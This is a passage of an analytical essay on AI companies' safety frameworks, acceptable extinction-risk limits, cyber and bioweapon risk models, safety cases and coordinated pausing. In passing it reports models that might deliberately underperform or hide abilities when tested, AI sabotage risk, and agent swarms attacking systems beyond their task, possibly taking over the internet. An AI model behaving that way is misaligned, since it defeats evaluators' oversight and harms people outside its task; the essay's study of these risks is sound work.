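Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This gives outsiders much less assurance than a commitment to pause would, because a commitment matters most when the company would rather not pause. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

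In November 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for a reckless race to build AI that can improve itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) adds that the signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably agree more about Anthropic's conduct than about how much risk is acceptable.

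### Inferring a limit from published numbers

xAI's framework contains numerical pass marks. Besides the limit of one in 20 on restricted requests, the company requires a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. These numbers describe the model's behaviour, so they are not limits on the probability of harm. If each restricted request has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who makes 20 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The resulting danger depends on how useful the answer is and what the person does with it.

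Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) comes closer to giving a probability of catastrophe. It prioritizes forms of AI sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Anthropic uses this figure to decide which threats to study, and a company can decline to study a threat closely without considering it acceptable. If the figure were treated as a limit on acceptable risk, and the existing risk were 10%, it would allow nearly five extra percentage points, or about 50 times the panel's limit.

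### Inferring a limit from a risk model

A risk model can convert a capability into an amount of expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the average harm per success. They do this with and without AI and add up the differences:

added harm = Σ[(attempts × success × harm) with AI − (attempts × success × harm) without AI].

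They then multiply the total by an exposure factor, which depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a programming interface and lower for access limited to vetted users. It can be higher if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As evidence of what AI can do, Anterola and colleagues use a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each model may process up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models work with. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in ten attempts. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

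They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI can also help defenders.

| Assumption about common attacks | Added harm a year |
|---|---|
| AI does not help defenders | $67.9 billion |
| AI defences prevent half the added harm | $43.1 billion |
| AI defences prevent all of it | $18.3 billion |

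Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, which they take from California's SB 53. To meet it, a company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access, or to 0.74% for a benchmark of $500 million. Keeping the model inside the company is the only option that clearly passes. Limiting access to vetted users might pass if independent audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked.

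Anterola and colleagues do not convert these amounts into extinction risks, but each can be matched to the risk that has the same expected harm. At $10 million a life, the benchmark equals 100 deaths a year, or a one-in-80-million yearly risk of killing everyone. Over ten years that is one in eight million, which is 8,000 times stricter than the panel's 0.1% limit. Even the $67.9 billion a year from public access equals a ten-year extinction risk of only about one in 118,000. A company that cared only about expected losses would be inconsistent if it refused public access because of this harm but accepted a 0.1% risk of extinction.

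The conversion conflicts with many moral theories. A contractualist would not accept that millions of small thefts can be as bad as a death, and someone who counts future people would treat extinction as far worse than any number of thefts. The benchmark also ignores the model's benefits. Cybercrime without AI already costs 500 times the benchmark, so computers and the internet would fail the same test, but hardly anyone would give them up for that reason.

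The inputs are also uncertain, since Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exposure factors and many of the other figures themselves. They also compare a yearly total with a legal figure for damage from a single incident. But changing their estimate of existing cybercrime does not alter the conclusion that the yearly total for public access exceeds $1 billion, because even the low estimate of $100 billion would give about $13.6 billion.

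### The proposed common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues want every company to adopt the same minimum thresholds, though each could set stricter ones. Their lowest cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar estimates. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of completing the 32-step attack was distinguishable from zero. The test fixes the number of attempts and the budget of 100 million tokens in advance, because models succeed more often with more tokens. Higher thresholds would cover models that independently discover software flaws or break into hardened systems.

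They chose zero because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, they require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range of plausible success rates, to be above zero. But one lucky attempt can still decide the result, because the lower end is above zero whenever the model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would exclude that case, but companies could dispute the 1% figure.

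The two models released in April 2026 show why a common threshold might help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards and a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview performed better on the simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected organisations, as Epoch AI (June 2026) recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, but its policy would not have prevented a wider release.

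Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. Where attackers have several ways to complete a stage, they use the chance that at least one works. AI that provides information may help greatly with planning but much less with the physical stages.

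A low chance that an attack will succeed is not enough to establish safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose planning succeeds 20% of the time and all the later stages together succeed 0.1% of the time. If AI made planning certain to succeed, an attack's overall chance of success would rise from 0.02% to 0.1%. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths per success, that would add 8,000 expected deaths a year. Anterola and colleagues do not estimate the number of attempts or deaths, so their model cannot yet produce such a total.

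One proposal for automated AI research sets a threshold based on the speed of progress. An assessor would measure AI progress, establish the usual trend and check whether a new model breaks it. Anthropic's threshold uses a similar idea. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means it grows 81-fold, which would normally take two years. Such a threshold could give warning of several dangers at once, but it does not measure how likely any of them is to kill people.

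### What leaders' forecasts reveal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an Axios conference in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. That his company continued to build it does not necessarily mean he accepts a 25% risk of catastrophe, which would be 250 times the panel's limit.

Amodei's 25% forecast does not show how much risk he thinks Anthropic adds, because he could give the same forecast whether the company raises or lowers the risk. For example, Anthropic's work lowers the risk by one percentage point if the risk would be 26% without the company, and raises it by one point if it would be 24%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a careful company's existence can lower the overall risk.

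He also rejects the comparison of AI to rolling "grim cosmic dice", because developers can change the odds. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Someone who expects to reduce a risk, or to stop if that proves impossible, has not accepted all of that risk. His forecast also covers many companies and includes outcomes less bad than extinction. People also sometimes continue with work they consider too dangerous because they want money or status.

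We can learn more from a decision about a single model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress by January. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the model would save a million lives a year. A six-week delay would then mean about 115,000 more deaths. If those people had as many years left as the average person, the delay would be worthwhile for people alive today only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least one in 69,000.

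If Anthropic reasoned this way, it expected at least that much improvement. But the company may have had other motives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community and that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

### The moral assumptions behind the frameworks

None of the companies says which moral theory it follows, but their rules favour some theories over others. Anthropic concludes in its February report that its continued development and deployment pass a "societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial work. Theories that add up welfare support this kind of test, but the result depends on whose welfare counts, which Anthropic does not specify. In the panel's example, a theory that counts only living people allows a 29% risk,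 while one that also counts future people allows 0.1%.

Marginal-risk tests also suit theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Anthropic promises that when it relies on such a test, it will analyse competitors' models, explain the benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to obtain regulation. It will also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. That absolute risk would matter more under a theory of rights, because a company can violate people's rights even if a rival would otherwise have done the same.

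Anthropic's old promise to keep risks below acceptable levels resembled the threshold version of a duty not to kill, in which no benefit can justify a risk above some level *t*. Microsoft's promise to pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk has the same form. Neither company gave a value for *t*. Anthropic explained its February change as a response to competition, but the change also replaced a fixed constraint with a comparison of risks and benefits. This substantial moral change would affect decisions even if Anthropic had no competitors close behind.

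The frameworks do not make a release depend on the consent of the people it endangers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Outside reviewers may publish criticism but have no veto. Anthropic does say that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. If democratic governments appointed those third parties, the arrangement would come closer to the kind of consent Häggström wants.

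No company assigns credences to moral theories or describes a rule for combining them. Judging every release by total costs and benefits amounts to following My Favourite Theory, with a theory of welfare as the favourite. Several companies block a release if a model fails any one of several tests. The tests concern different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a company could base them all on a single moral theory. The rule therefore doesn't necessarily give each moral theory a veto, though it resembles one that does. A company that wanted a compromise between theories could copy HSE's three bands of risk.

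### Confidence without probabilities

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that the companies' frameworks imply far more confidence than anyone should have. They reviewed five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after taking precautions, or how to estimate that risk.

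They argue that a company can pass all its own tests and still release a dangerous model. It may not have thought of the danger, its tests may have missed the dangerous ability, or its safeguards may not work. If each of these failures independently has a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is almost 6%. Tests also show only the least a model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more, and a capable model might deliberately perform badly when tested.

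Collman and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's March 2025 policy, in which the company left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Yet the company also promised a compelling case that none of the threats it had left unexamined posed a substantial risk. Not understanding a danger is a reason to be uncertain about it, not evidence that it is small.

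They want companies to publish probabilities, even rough ones, that account for dangers nobody has identified. They suspect that companies avoid doing so because an honest estimate would be unacceptably high. That is speculation about motives, and a company could instead publish a misleadingly low number. But asking for an estimate is reasonable, because anyone who judges that benefits justify a risk is already assuming something about how large the risk is.

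Anthropic's newer Risk Reports meet part of this demand by explaining the company's reasoning about each threat and rating the risk in words. In February 2026 the company rated the risk from sabotage by its AI models "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

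By August, Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap supports the MIRI researchers' point that companies should allow for mistakes they have not yet found.

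Verbal ratings are also hard to compare with a numerical limit. In the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic calls one severe and undetected form of misalignment "very unlikely" and says it is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%, and that such a model would cause extinction unless stopped. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the risk is 0.4%, four times the panel's limit. If it means 0.01%, the risk is 0.004%, one twenty-fifth of the limit. Both readings are natural, so the ratings can't be used to determine whether the model is within the limit.

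Anthropic says it avoids precise thresholds because tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or stop a safe model, and because its most accurate tests change often. It has also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future models. It therefore prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, but concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that many models had already crossed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. The company thought the wording did not describe the danger it had in mind. In May it rewrote the threshold so that a model crosses it only if it can replace scarce world-leading experts, rather than just provide significant help. The new wording may well be better, but a threshold does little to restrain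 a company that can redefine it after its models reach it. A company could also change a numerical limit, but outsiders would at least see that it had risen, for example from 0.1% to 1%.

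## Applying a limit when the probability is unknown and rivals may deploy

A developer that adopted the example panel's 0.1% limit would still have to show that its model met it. Nobody can measure how often a model causes extinction, so the developer would have to rely on an argument that might be wrong. It would also have to decide what to do if its rivals were about to release dangerous models anyway.

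### When the safety argument may be flawed

Suppose a careful report puts a model's risk of causing extinction at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. The full risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is

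0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. That is 100 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the report's estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the total.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. The 1% risk if the argument is flawed is more of a guess, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

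The same problem affects much smaller estimates. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10<sup>−40</sup>, but nobody can be that sure of their own reasoning. Ord and colleagues point out that an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall, so correcting a flaw in the reasoning could raise it much more than lower it.

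This means developers cannot show that they meet some limits. If a flawed argument would mean a 1% risk, a developer could meet a one-in-a-million limit only if the chance of a flaw were below one in 10,000. Under the panel's 0.1% limit, that chance could be as high as 10%. No argument could plausibly meet HSE's extended criterion of one in 80 billion over ten years. Anyone who favours a limit that strict is in effect calling for a ban, and would be clearer saying so.

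Adding a second, independent argument reduces the total risk to about two in a million if each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, because the chance that both are flawed is only one in 10,000. But arguments about AI often share assumptions, such as that the model isn't hiding its abilities during tests. If half of each argument's 1% comes from one shared assumption, the total risk is still about one in 20,000.

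### How reliable the estimates are

Recent work on AI risk gives little reason to think that the chance of a flaw is as low as 1%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on the best methods for modeling AI risk, although the EU tells developers to use them in its code of practice. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace transfer poorly to AI because they require a list of possible failures.

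*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has thought of. It suggests that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses in a specific scenario where a radioactive car bomb explodes in Atlanta. The process could uncover neglected dangers and show that others are exaggerated, but it could never show that the list of scenarios was complete.

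Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Such a case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes attaching a probability to the claim, which would supply one of the inputs to Ord and colleagues' formula.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases tend to rest on developers' failure to find problems at the time of release. Aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not just because they don't crash in tests. Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that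 means a developer's safety argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the model's risk would be 1% if it were, the total risk is at least 0.3%. The model would then fail the panel's limit even if the developer had argued that its risk was zero.

People have to decide using rough probabilities when they lack better ones, because doing nothing is also a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of disaster without data from large statistical trials.

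### Four rules for a range of estimates

Suppose five equally credible assessors put a model's risk at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05% and 0.3%. Whether the model meets the 0.1% limit depends on how the developer uses these estimates.

| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 0.076% | Release |
| Use the highest estimate | 0.3% | Withhold |
| Require the mean to be at most a tenth of the limit | 0.076%, compared with 0.01% | Withhold |
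| Require 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit | 80% confidence | Withhold |

The mean suits theories that judge a release by its expected value, whether they count only living people or future people too. It is less lenient than it looks, because the highest estimate accounts for almost four-fifths of it. The median, 0.02%, would not change even if the most worried assessor had said 50%.

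Using the highest risk estimate suits a theory on which imposing a risk above some threshold violates people's rights, since someone who holds that theory may not want to gamble on the true risk being below the threshold. But one alarmed assessor could then block any release. The rule also leaves out the worst case of withholding a model, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop.

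A safety margin suits risk-averse people under any moral theory. *Silent Revision* (2026) records that xAI's framework includes a "margin of security". For a risk-neutral person, a margin makes sense only as a correction for something the estimates leave out, and multiplying may be the wrong correction. Suppose the estimate is one in a million, but a possible flaw brings the true figure to one in 10,000. Multiplying the estimate by ten gives one in 100,000, which is still ten times too low. Adding an explicit allowance for flaws would be better.

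The 95% rule places the burden of proof on the developer. If the government instead had to show that the risk was above the limit, the same evidence might leave it only 20% confident, and the release would go ahead. Rights theories and contractualism support putting the burden on the developer because whoever endangers other people owes them a justification. Theories about outcomes can support it on practical grounds, because the developer knows its model best and profits from a low estimate. But if the model would cure diseases, a very high standard of proof could lead to more deaths than it prevented.

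Ziosi and colleagues mention another approach, robust decision making, which climate planners use but which the paper considers largely untested for frontier AI. It tests each option against many possible futures and several measures of success, instead of relying on one best estimate.

### When rivals will deploy anyway

Now suppose a company's rivals will deploy whatever it does, so the total risk of extinction is 4.5% if the company withholds its model and 4.8% if it deploys. These figures are also invented. Both totals are far above the panel's limit, but the company controls only the 0.3 percentage points that its own deployment would add.

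If acts are judged by their outcomes, the relevant risk is the extra 0.3 percentage points that the company's model adds. Humanity avoids catastrophe 95.5% of the time without the model and 95.2% of the time with it, so the model must make a future without catastrophe about 0.3% better to be worth deploying. For people with an average of 40 years left, that means about 46 more days of life than the rivals' models would provide.

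A theory of rights may count the whole risk that the company's own model imposes, which could be much larger than the increase in total risk. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, but 1.7 of those 2 percentage points cover cases where a rival's model would have caused one anyway. Deploying the model raises the total risk by only 0.3 points, yet the company imposes a 2% risk of killing everyone. If the duty not to kill concerns what each agent does, the company cannot subtract deaths that somebody else would have caused. One objection is that the victims would hardly care whose model killed them.

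Contractualism could support counting either the 0.3-point increase or the whole 4.8%. Each person's prospects worsen by only 0.3 points, which favours the smaller figure. But contractualists ask which principles people could reasonably reject, and a principle that lets a company deploy because others will gives every company the same excuse. Anyone assessing that principle should therefore count the whole 4.8%.

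As in the earlier pandemic example, releases that all pass a marginal test can together exceed any limit on the total. The 4.8% could have come from 16 releases that each added 0.3 percentage points. A marginal test therefore needs a separate cap on the total.

*On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) describes a similar failure before the 2008 financial crisis. Each large firm modelled the risks on its own balance sheet, but no regulator was responsible for monitoring the correlations between firms, where a danger was growing. Koessler and colleagues warn that if AI companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Williams and colleagues add that standards could collapse suddenly if one company's defection led many others to weaken their safeguards at once.

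### Staying at the frontier

A company might argue that the 0.3 points leave out its good influence on rivals. If its example lowered their 4.5% risk by a tenth, the total after deployment would be about 4.35%, less than the 4.5% if it had stayed out. If competition from the company made rivals hurry and raised their risk by a tenth, the total would be about 5.25%. The case for staying at the frontier depends largely on which of these effects is bigger.

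Dario Amodei makes the best-known version of this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. In the November sequel, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

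The September essay also argues for slowing down. Amodei's reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee would have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals.

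Critics doubt that a company can lead the race and also slow it. Amodei concedes in the sequel that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic also induces others to race to superintelligence. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

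Amodei's examples from recruitment are some evidence that a careful company can improve its rivals' practices. They don't show that the improvement outweighs the acceleration, and nobody has measured either effect. A company that relies on this argument should at least publish its estimates of both, since it benefits if people believe the improvement is larger.

### Conditional commitments

A company could instead promise to follow a strict limit if its rivals do the same. In the example, the company can remove only 0.3 percentage points of risk by acting alone, but the total would fall by 4.7 points if every developer kept to a shared limit of 0.1%. The company also gives up little by making the promise, because it can act as before if the others refuse.

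Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposes a scheme of this kind, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. If a promise applies only when every rival joins, one careless company can release all the others by refusing to join, as could happen with Anthropic's current promises. A promise that took effect once four of five companies had joined would be harder to undermine, though the four would have to accept some competitive loss. Companies would also need a way to check on each other, which outside evaluators might provide. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination would need government support to be legal.

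Westover doubts that promises to stop later are believable. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A company that slows down now makes a real sacrifice, which shows rivals and foreign governments that it is serious. He prefers immediate rules, such as a ban on using any model for AI research until it is six months old.

### Staged release and the value of waiting

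Two models can have the same average risk and yet call for different decisions. Suppose one model has a 0.3% risk that no test could reduce. The other has a 3% chance of containing a flaw, which would give it a 10% risk, and is otherwise safe. Its average risk is also 0.3%. If a three-month trial with a few vetted users would reveal the flaw 80% of the time, and the developer would then withhold the model, the risk falls to

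0.03 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06%,

which meets the panel's limit. This assumes that the trial itself is safe. If the model would save a million lives a year, the trial costs about 250,000 lives but prevents about 19 million expected deaths. For the first model, the trial would cost just as much and achieve nothing.

A staged release works only if the developer can reverse it. Developers cannot take back a model's weights once they publish them, so they have to learn about the model's risks before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones.

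The value of waiting also depends on what people do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about dangerous ones. He now expects an extra year or two of alignment work to reduce the risk greatly. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He also estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

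Waiting can also close off options. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause might mean that nobody ever builds superintelligence. This argument is speculative, and it applies to a long general halt, not to a three-month trial. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) worries more that international restraint could concentrate power or cede ground to authoritarian governments. He still favours "building the brakes", so that humanity can slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears.

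The same reasoning applies to moral uncertainty. A panel that withholds a model can still release it if it later becomes convinced that only living people count, although the people who died in the meantime are a permanent loss. If the panel releases the model and the model causes extinction, nobody will be left to change their mind. A panel that expects to learn more about morality therefore has an extra reason to wait.

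That reason is stronger the faster the panel would learn. Six months of philosophy is unlikely to settle whether future people count morally. But in that time a developer could ask the public what risks it would accept and for what benefits, and the panel would learn a good deal about whether people consent.
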